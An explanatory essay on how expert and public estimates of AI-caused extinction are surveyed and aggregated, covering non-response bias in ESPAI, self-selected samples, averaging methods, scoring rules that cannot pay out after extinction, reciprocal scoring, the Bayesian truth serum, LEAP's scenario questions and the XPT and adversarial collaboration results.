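Christiano thought a threefold bias implausible, since the invitation didn't mention risk. He expected a factor closer to 1.5, about as large as the gaps in response rate between academics and industry researchers or between junior and senior authors. With a bias of that size, a reported 40% could really be 30% or 50%, which he did not consider a serious problem.

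He was discussing the share who give 10% or more, and he seems right about that, because a large minority remains under any moderate bias. The median is more sensitive to bias. Once people who would give 5% or more are about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, fewer than half of all researchers would give 5% or more, so the true median is below 5%.

So it matters whether replying has anything to do with opinions about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average, women 66%, authors with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. (Mitchell had guessed that junior people, who get less email, would reply more often, and the figure for citations fits her guess.)

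An organiser can correct such imbalances by weighting replies. For example, each industry researcher could count 1 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6 times, to make up for those who didn't reply. ESPAI counts every reply equally. Another commenter, Joshua Blake, wanted to see weights but expected them to make little difference, and the published breakdowns support him. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, while people who had studied in Asia gave 10%, so more replies from Asia would raise the result slightly. But weights can only correct for traits that the organisers know for both respondents and non-respondents, and nobody knows what the non-respondents think about extinction.

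AI Impacts' best evidence that committed worriers don't account for its survey's median comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. For them, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because AI frightens them. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

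The argument is weaker against the opposite possibility, that sceptics stay away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. Mitchell ignored the invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work.

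Only a limited number of people can have done what Dietterich did. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, and they can see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction. If all of them would have answered below 5%, including them would lower the share giving 5% or more from 57.8% to 49%, and the median to just under 5%. That assumption is surely too extreme, since many must have left because they were busy.

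Others may have refused without opening the form. In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve people used it, and two said one of their reasons was that they disliked what such research might lead to. AI Impacts takes this as a hint that up to a tenth of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. A tenth of non-respondents would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of these people would have answered below 5%, and everyone else resembles those who replied, 53% would still have answered 5% or more.

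The organisers' reputation could also affect who replies. AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival, and researchers who dislike the movement may have recognised the names on the email. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its alarm about AI. Each had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment.

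In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, more than 4,000 researchers described their concerns in their own words, and only 3% named the existential threat as their greatest worry. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, so critics who dismiss ESPAI because its response rate was 15% can hardly rely on this survey instead. The result is also compatible with ESPAI's, because a researcher who gives catastrophe a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

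The evidence makes a large bias unlikely, but none of these checks can exclude a ratio as small as 1.4. The median for all the researchers on the list is therefore probably 5% or a little less, and perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of them would give 10% or more. AI Impacts suggests a better test: offer some people far more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents are less worried.

### Two groups that selected themselves

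Selection affects results much more when the people asked have gathered because of their interest in the danger. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the ESPAI median, and the highest was 95%.

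People who think the risk from AI is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it, so surveys of people in the field miss most of them. Choosing whom to invite narrows the group further. After guests at an event about existential risk were surveyed, one reader of the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular circle within effective altruism, had recommended memos by prominent members of that circle, and had then presented the answers as the view of the field's leaders. The reader guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk. One of the organisers accepted that the guests leaned towards the circle, as one would expect at such an event, but he believed that many had answered before they read the memos. He also pointed out that the guests' own votes had decided which memos were most prominent.

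Another critic listed schools of thought that the meeting might have neglected, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning. An attendee thought that about half of the listed schools were decently represented. MIRI and the pause campaigners are among the most worried people in the debate, so inviting more of them would probably have raised the median, while inviting more academics would probably have lowered it. The criticism therefore doesn't imply that 25% is too high, even as a summary of the views of people who work on the risk.

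The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One said humanity would not count as disempowered if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around. Another excluded futures in which humanity deliberately hands over to a successor species that shares many of its values. A third put extinction below 10% and gave permanent disempowerment a significant chance, but said such a future might not be bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today. The question also did not mention AI. One person said most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Quoting 25% as these experts' p(doom) from AI therefore misstates both the cause and the outcome.

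A month later, an audience at Harvard University gave even higher numbers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people who came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

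The survey question came from ESPAI, with two changes. Respondents chose among seven ranges instead of typing a number, and the question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI. The most obvious reason for the gap is that people who think the subject is nonsense rarely attend an evening talk about it. The added assumption, the ranges and the two years between the surveys may also explain part of it.

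A second question, which did not make that assumption, gave a similar result. Before the event, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 students about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed. The audience included only four undergraduates, so the two groups differed in age as well as in their interest in the subject.

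Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. Afterwards the median answer was in the 60–80% range and the mean was 56.9%. A third of the participants (29) had moved up, six had moved down and 54 had not changed their answer. The mean rose by about six points, and the median seems to have risen by 20 only because the middle ranges are 20 points wide.

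The 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments changed their answers most. Nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one, which is too few to establish anything. All the groups had started with similar estimates. Average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise among those who had heard only a little.

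The design's main strength is that the same people answered twice, so a change in who was in the room cannot explain the shift. But no comparison group heard a different speaker or simply answered the question twice, so the study cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the wish to agree with a speaker one has just applauded. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this problem and also warn that they studied one speaker at one event. The speaker also co-wrote the study. The results show that an hour on the subject can shift interested newcomers' answers, at least while they are still in the hall. They are not an estimate of what people at Harvard or the wider public believe, before or after such a talk.

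### Random samples and opt-in panels

Pollsters can keep enthusiasts from dominating a survey of the general public by using a probability sample, in which they choose people at random from the whole population and nobody gets in by volunteering. An opt-in panel, by contrast, consists of people who signed up on a website, often for small rewards.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American polls on AI and leaves out every opt-in poll. Quinnipiac rang randomly generated telephone numbers. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos used online panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses. All five weighted their results to match the adult population. Many people approached for a random sample refuse to take part, so non-response bias is still possible, but the pollster at least controls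 who is approached.

As an example of what can go wrong with opt-in polls, Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Careless answers may explain much of such a gap, since people who fill in surveys for rewards have a reason to click quickly. If 18 in every 100 respondents tick "agree" to everything and 3% of the rest agree, the poll will show about 20%. The same 18 people would raise a true figure of 50% only to 59%.

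Opt-in polls are least reliable about beliefs that few people hold, which may include a strong conviction that AI will kill everyone. Weighting does not fix this, because it can correct for having too few young men in a sample but not for careless answers from those who are in it.

### Five replies and three averages

Whoever combines the replies has to choose an average. If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%.

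A third method, popular among forecasters, is the geometric mean of the odds. It takes three steps.

1. Convert each probability into odds: 0.001 ÷ 0.999 = 0.001001, then 0.010101, 0.052632, 0.111111 and 1.
2. Multiply the five odds together, which gives about 0.000000059, and take the fifth root, which is about 0.0358.
3. Convert back into a probability: 0.0358 ÷ 1.0358 = 3.5%.

The same five answers give an average of 3.5%, 5% or 13.2%, depending on the method. The next table shows how each average changes when one of the five people changes their answer.

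| Replies | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The 0.1% becomes one in a million | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |
| The 5% becomes 3% | 3% | 12.8% | 3.1% |

The median is the natural choice for describing what a typical member of the group thinks. It doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which protects it from joke answers and typing errors. But it also loses information, because it would still be 5% if the two highest answers were both 99%.

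The mean suits a reader who believes that one of the five people is right but has no idea which. If each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the overall probability of catastrophe is the mean of their answers. This is a strong argument for using the mean when deciding how much to spend on prevention, because a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 50% should affect that decision. But a single thoughtless answer of 50% counts as much as a considered one and outweighs all the low answers.

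The geometric mean of odds makes most sense if the five people have seen different evidence and are all reasoning well. It treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as important as the step from 1% to 10%. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds also double, so the result is the same whether people update before or after their answers are combined. This isn't true of the arithmetic mean. Doubling the odds of 13.2% gives 23%, but doubling each person's odds first and then taking the arithmetic mean gives 19%. However, the geometric mean of odds is extremely sensitive to tiny probabilities. In the table, changing one person's answer from 0.1% to one in a million cut the result by about three quarters, and a single answer of 0% would make the combined probability zero.

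In ESPAI, the general question on extinction or disempowerment had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because of the more worried half of respondents. The lower half each gave 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean. The upper half must contribute at least the other 13.7 points, so they gave at least 27% on average. Chance in who happened to get the question cannot explain the gap, because with 1,321 answers and the spread that Grace and colleagues report, the mean has a margin of error of little more than one point.

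It is fair to report that the typical AI researcher says 5%. A policymaker who wants a single probability, and sees no reason to trust one researcher over another, has a case for using 16%, although that figure depends heavily on how carefully the most worried respondents answered. Blake prefers the geometric mean of odds and argues that the median and the mean both give too little weight to very low and very high answers, so both come out too close to 50%. That is true of the mean in the example above, but the median can fall on either side of the geometric mean of odds, as the third row of the table shows. Some ESPAI respondents entered 0%, so anyone using Blake's method would first have to replace those zeros with a small number. Choosing 0.1% rather than one in a million could change the result a good deal.

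Rounding limits the precision of all three measures. AI Impacts found that the answers at the 45th and 50th percentiles were both 5%, so the respondents between them must have written exactly 5%. This clustering keeps the median steady when a few people drop out, but it also makes the median imprecise, because people who believe 3% and people who believe 7% may both write 5%. Blake suspects that many people used 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and he treats it as an upper bound on the researchers' true median. The share giving at least 10% is also imprecise, since it includes anyone who thought 8% and rounded up. Rounding affects the mean least, because errors from rounding up and rounding down partly cancel out.

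## Rewarding honest forecasts that cannot be checked in time

ESPAI offers the same payment for any completed form, so a researcher who writes 5% to mean "small chance, don't know" loses nothing by it. Forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy, which gives people a reason to think hard and report what they really believe. Organisers normally work out the payment by comparing each forecast with what later happened, but nobody could do that and pay out after human extinction.

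### The Brier score

Murphy and colleagues score LEAP's yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, a standard rule among forecasters. The organiser waits for the outcome, counts it as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and calculates a penalty:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance gets a penalty of 0.7², or 0.49, if it happens and 0.3², or 0.09, if it doesn't.

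The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state their true belief. The next table shows the choices of someone who privately gives an event a 10% chance.

| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens (10% likely) | Penalty if it doesn't (90% likely) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
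| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.130 |

The same holds for any belief. If a forecaster believes *b* and states *q*, the expected penalty is

*b*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *b*)*q*² = *b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)²

The forecaster's statement does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is the added penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only when *q* equals *b*. This result depends on squaring the error. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the forecaster in the table would expect a penalty of 0.18 for an honest 10% and only 0.10 for a dishonest 0%.

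How the organiser turns scores into money also matters. Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top performers can encourage people to exaggerate, because someone who makes an extreme forecast is more likely to finish first or last, and finishing last pays no less than finishing in the middle.

### Nobody collects after extinction

Suppose the event in the table is human extinction. If it happens, nobody is left to impose or bear the penalty, so only the survival column counts. The expected penalty falls to 0.9 × *q*², which is 0.081 for stating 30%, 0.009 for stating 10% and 0 for stating 0%. The forecaster therefore does best by stating 0%, whatever they believe.

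Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives a business example of the problem. A manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy once the quarter is over. The employee will be paid only if the firm survives, and so has a financial incentive to report zero risk. Reputational rewards have the same flaw when the forecast is about the end of the world, because nobody would be left to credit a forecaster who predicted it.

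Lehmann notes that proper scoring still works when an organiser has only a small chance of checking a forecast, because this shrinks every expected penalty by the same factor. But the chance of a check must be the same whether or not the event happens, so this doesn't work for extinction, after which nobody could check. In principle, an organiser could pay worried forecasters now and reclaim a larger sum from them if humanity survives, but for a question about 2100, someone would have to collect the money from the forecasters' heirs.

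Very small probabilities cause a separate difficulty, even for disasters that would leave plenty of people alive to settle the payments. A forecaster who believes 1% and states 0.1% adds only 0.009², or 0.000081, to the expected penalty. If the organiser charges $10,000 for a full penalty of 1, this misstatement costs 81 cents on average, whereas stating 0% while believing 10% would cost $100. If the disaster doesn't happen, the person who stated 1% pays a dollar and the person who stated 0.1% pays a cent. Few people would think hard about which number to state for so little money.

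Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the XPT, uses this point to defend the tournament's figures. Forecasters giving answers as low as 3% and 0.4% had little to gain from misstating their beliefs, and everyone knew that humanity's survival would be little evidence of who was right. This is a fair reply to the charge that the payoffs distorted the answers, but it also means that payments tied to the outcome would have done almost nothing to make forecasters answer carefully.

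Some proper scoring rules penalize forecasters more heavily than others for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% gets a penalty of 6.9, and one who said 1% gets 4.6. This helps with rare events that most people survive, such as a bad pandemic, but not with extinction, because no forecaster would be left to receive the penalty.

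### Paying forecasters to predict one another

When an outcome can't be checked in time, forecasts could perhaps be scored against other people's judgements. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using such "intersubjective" measures alongside ordinary accuracy scores, because feedback on existential risks is slow and there are no good stand-ins for long-run outcomes. The best-tested of these measures is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) roughly as follows.

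1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot talk to each other.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organiser calculates both medians and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

The organiser can pay forecasters within weeks, while everyone is alive, which avoids the extinction payoff problem. The method relies on each forecaster expecting the other team to look for the truth. If they expect that, their own careful estimate is their best guide to the other team's answer.

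But people can also agree without careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the other two have to do it as well.

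Rewarding forecasters for matching a reference group's forecast assumes that people who work hard will arrive at the same number. Participants in the XPT still disagreed about AI after months of work. A forecaster paid to match the tournament's superforecasters on extinction from AI should answer about 0.4%, but one paid to match its AI experts should answer about 3%. The organiser's choice of reference group would largely determine the result.

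A simple calculation shows how strong this pull can be. In the formal model by Karger and colleagues, forecasters care both about being right and about matching the others, and the best answer is a weighted average:

stated forecast = (*t* × own belief + *m* × expected answer of the others) ÷ (*t* + *m*)

Here *t* is the weight on truth and *m* is the weight on matching. If everyone has unbiased information, a forecaster expects others to give the same answer they believe themselves, so they report that belief. But a forecaster who believes 10%, expects the other team to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize for matching as about the truth does best by answering (10 + 9) ÷ 10, or 1.9%. The organiser would see reassuring agreement around 1% and never learn that the forecaster believed 10%.

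Private knowledge can get lost in the same way. Lehmann illustrates this with a simpler game that pays two players if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the fact is so obscure that each person has only a 1% chance, the chance that all of them miss it is about 61%.

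Forecasters may also be lazy or collude with a friend on the other team. Organisers can respond by keeping team membership secret, requiring visible contributions to discussion, and judging written reasons separately.

### The experiment on reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. They randomly assigned these people to three groups. They told the first group that the five forecasters closest to the real outcomes would win $100 each, the second that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third that the winners would be drawn by lot. The 17 superforecasters on the panel answered the same questions and competed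 to be closest to the real outcomes.

In the table below, zero is the average error of the unscored group, and lower numbers are better. (Even the unscored group's median is below zero, because a few wild forecasts raised its average.)

| Group | People | Median error, central estimates | Median error, full range of estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
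| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Both scored groups clearly did better than the unscored one. Reciprocal scoring improved central estimates about 95% as much as ordinary scoring did, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.40). On the measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, it produced about two thirds as much improvement, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

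The promise of a prize for matching skilled forecasters makes people more accurate, at least on questions like these. Lehmann calls the results very promising but points out that the experiment departed from the method's core idea, which is that participants predict one another. Instead, they predicted a separate panel of proven experts. They may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth, in which case they could simply aim for the truth themselves. That approach is harder to justify when the reference group has no record on the question. Participants could also look up last week's oil price, whereas no comparable figure exists for the risk of extinction from AI.

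In another study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen top forecasters to predict each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths under 13 possible policies. The forecasters' estimates converged, and the researchers judge that their ranking of the policies holds up in hindsight. The convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because the prize rewarded it.

### The Bayesian truth serum

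In the Bayesian truth serum, a method psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People then earn rewards for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

Suppose an organiser asks 1,000 researchers whether they put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century above 10%, and what share of the group they expect to say yes. The average prediction is 20%, but 30% say yes. Everyone who said yes scores the natural logarithm of 0.30 ÷ 0.20, which is +0.41, and everyone who said no scores the natural logarithm of 0.70 ÷ 0.80, which is −0.13. A further payment for accurate predictions gives people a reason to make them carefully.

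This favours honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A researcher who privately puts the risk above 10% will usually expect more people to agree than a researcher who doesn't. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts on average, which makes it look like the better answer to give. The argument requires a large group whose members start from similar assumptions and expect everyone else to be honest.

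The Bayesian truth serum may fail to reward honesty if participants don't expect others to be honest. It belongs to a wider family of methods, called peer prediction, that score people against one another. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that truth-telling is only one of many equilibria under these methods, and that uninformative equilibria can bring rewards at least as high. Later researchers designed more robust versions of the serum. The mathematics is also hard to explain to participants, who can't respond to an incentive they don't understand. Karger and colleagues cite one study in which the serum improved honesty in online surveys. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann finds the evidence for them generally weak and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

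Even if Bayesian truth serum worked perfectly, it would only reveal what people believe. That would help show whether researchers hide or exaggerate their fears, but their sincere answers could still be uninformed.

### Conditional forecasts and early signs

Organisers can also divide an uncheckable question into parts and score the parts that can be checked. They might ask how likely very capable AI is by 2030, and then how likely a catastrophe is if such AI arrives. The first forecast can be scored in 2030, but the second is as hard to score as the original question, and people usually disagree most about it.

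Conditional forecasts also mislead when readers take them as estimates of what a policy would do. Karger and colleagues use the example of compulsory face masks in a pandemic. Suppose a forecaster knows that masks cut deaths by a fifth. She thinks a severe pandemic, with 500,000 deaths if there is no mandate, is as likely as a mild one, with 100,000. She expects the government to impose a mandate in 90% of severe pandemics and 10% of mild ones.

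- If there is a mandate, the pandemic is probably severe, so she forecasts 0.9 × 400,000 + 0.1 × 80,000 = 368,000 deaths.
- If there is no mandate, it is probably mild, so she forecasts 0.1 × 500,000 + 0.9 × 100,000 = 140,000 deaths.

Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes masks look deadly. Comparing forecasts of AI catastrophe with and without strict regulation would mislead in the same way, since governments are more likely to regulate strictly if AI has already shown itself to be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* presents the problem as an argument against conditional prediction markets. Karger and colleagues avoid it by telling forecasters to assume that the government acts immediately and that everything else stays the same. But nobody will ever observe that scenario, so the organiser again needs something like reciprocal scoring.

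Near-term indicators are easier to score. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. An earlier LEAP wave asked about a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that new results soon suggested the median expert had been far too cautious.

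Such quick feedback can show who follows the field closely, but luck in the outcomes makes skill harder to measure. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* therefore examines scoring people against their peers' combined forecasts. A larger weakness of indicators is that people can agree about them and still disagree about catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts and superforecasters in the XPT were far apart on extinction but gave similar forecasts of AI's test scores in 2030. Those scores will therefore do little to settle which group was closer on extinction.

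### LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, shows how trying to make a question scorable can change what it measures. To get the panel's view of the general speed of AI progress, Murphy and colleagues described three possible worlds at the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Freelance software work | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles about half of the jobs that take an expert eight hours | They make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, with occasional help |
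| Moderate | AI handles almost all jobs of up to five days | They do the same in any American home, without help |
| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | They do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

No official statistic will show which scenario has occurred, so the researchers planned to ask the panel in December 2030 which one best matches reality. In 2025, they asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. On average, the experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

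The first report presented these figures as probabilities, with "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. But an expected share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure she will win the election.

LEAP scores such predictions by squared error, so a panelist's best answer is the average share they expect:

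answer = P(rapid) × share choosing rapid if it is rapid + P(not rapid) × share choosing rapid if it isn't

Three panelists with very different beliefs could therefore all answer 23%.

| Panelist's probability of rapid progress | Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 95% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
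| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only the panelist in the middle row, who trusts the future panel completely, gives an answer that equals their own probability.

Two readers of the report found the mistake in November 2025. One noticed that the question had never asked for a probability, and the other worked through the consequences and persuaded the institute. By early December it had changed the wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording doesn't fix the answers themselves, because at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question too, and nobody knows how many others gave their own probability instead of a predicted share. One of the institute's researchers replied that the criticism was useful but had no large effect on the results, since each of the report's five main findings rested on several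 pieces of evidence. That is fair, but this question was closer than any other in the report to what most readers wanted to know.

One of the two readers also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one included capable household robots and songs as good as a major label's releases. A panelist who expected less could not reject all three scenarios, and seeing such a world labelled "slow" might have made rapid progress seem more normal. One of the report's authors answered that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. AI's progress since then, especially in software, has made that scenario look less ambitious. But the 28% still combines people who expected roughly the slow scenario with people who expected almost no progress, and a fourth option would have separated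 them.

The institute asked about votes because it wanted to measure the panel's accuracy, and because it trusts the panel's collective verdict more than any single expert's, since a stubborn member might call progress rapid whatever happens. In its eighth wave, it asked a clearer question of the same kind, which was how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. This answer is a real probability, because a majority will either agree or not. But it concerns the panel's opinion, so a sceptic could reasonably give a high figure while expecting the panel to be wrong.

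LEAP's questions therefore trade ease of scoring against relevance. The question about software tasks is easy to score, but its answers reveal little about humanity's future. The vote on scenarios is closer to what people care about, but its answers mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Murphy and colleagues called the question of AI's overall impact on society by 2040 "inherently subjective" and offered $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations instead of scoring the answers. An organiser can ask people for both a plain belief and a scorable prediction, then give more weight to the beliefs of those who predict well. This works only if skill at forecasting next year's test scores carries over to judging a catastrophe that has never happened.

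## What structured discussion does to the estimates

An organiser who can't check a forecast can still ask the forecaster to defend it to someone who disagrees. If the two have read different things, exchanging reasons should bring their estimates closer. Researchers have run three substantial exercises of this kind on AI risk since 2022, but these have not produced the agreement some people hoped for.

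### Five months of argument in the XPT

The 169 participants in the XPT were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear war. Over four stages, they made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams, with superforecasters and experts in the same teams in later stages. They had to write down the reasons for their forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future.

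Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the risk from AI is almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction, and neither group changed the other's estimates much. The gap in extinction estimates was much larger for AI than for nuclear weapons or biological threats, but the experts gave higher figures for those too. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a general difference in how the two groups judge disasters.

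The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Some participants doubted that there was much real argument. Damien Laird wrote that his team posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Another participant estimated that only a third of his group joined the discussion. A third participant met forecasters who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He admitted he had been unprepared to explain his view to intelligent people who thought recent progress was mostly hype. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although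 the organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

These complaints come from a handful of people in a few teams, and one participant remembered good discussions in the later stages. But they suggest that the two sides may have failed to agree because they never properly engaged with each other.

### Eight weeks of sceptics and worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration. In this method, opponents work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

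Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The researchers matched these sceptics with 11 people they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent, whose position they had to summarise. The sceptics also read background material on the case for concern and could question AI risk specialists, including one from Google DeepMind.

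The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than ESPAI's. It would not include a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines.

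| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them, but debate seems to explain little of this change. Three of the six attributed their change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. The sixth gave no reason.

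Poor understanding of each other's arguments does not explain the disagreement well either. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had said for itself. However, the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

The lack of conversions is not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

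### Looking for a question that would change minds

Participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", which are questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on the best 33 and spent about an hour on each of four questions developed from them. For each question they said how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if it did not happen:

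P(catastrophe if no event) = (P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe if event)) ÷ (1 − P(event))

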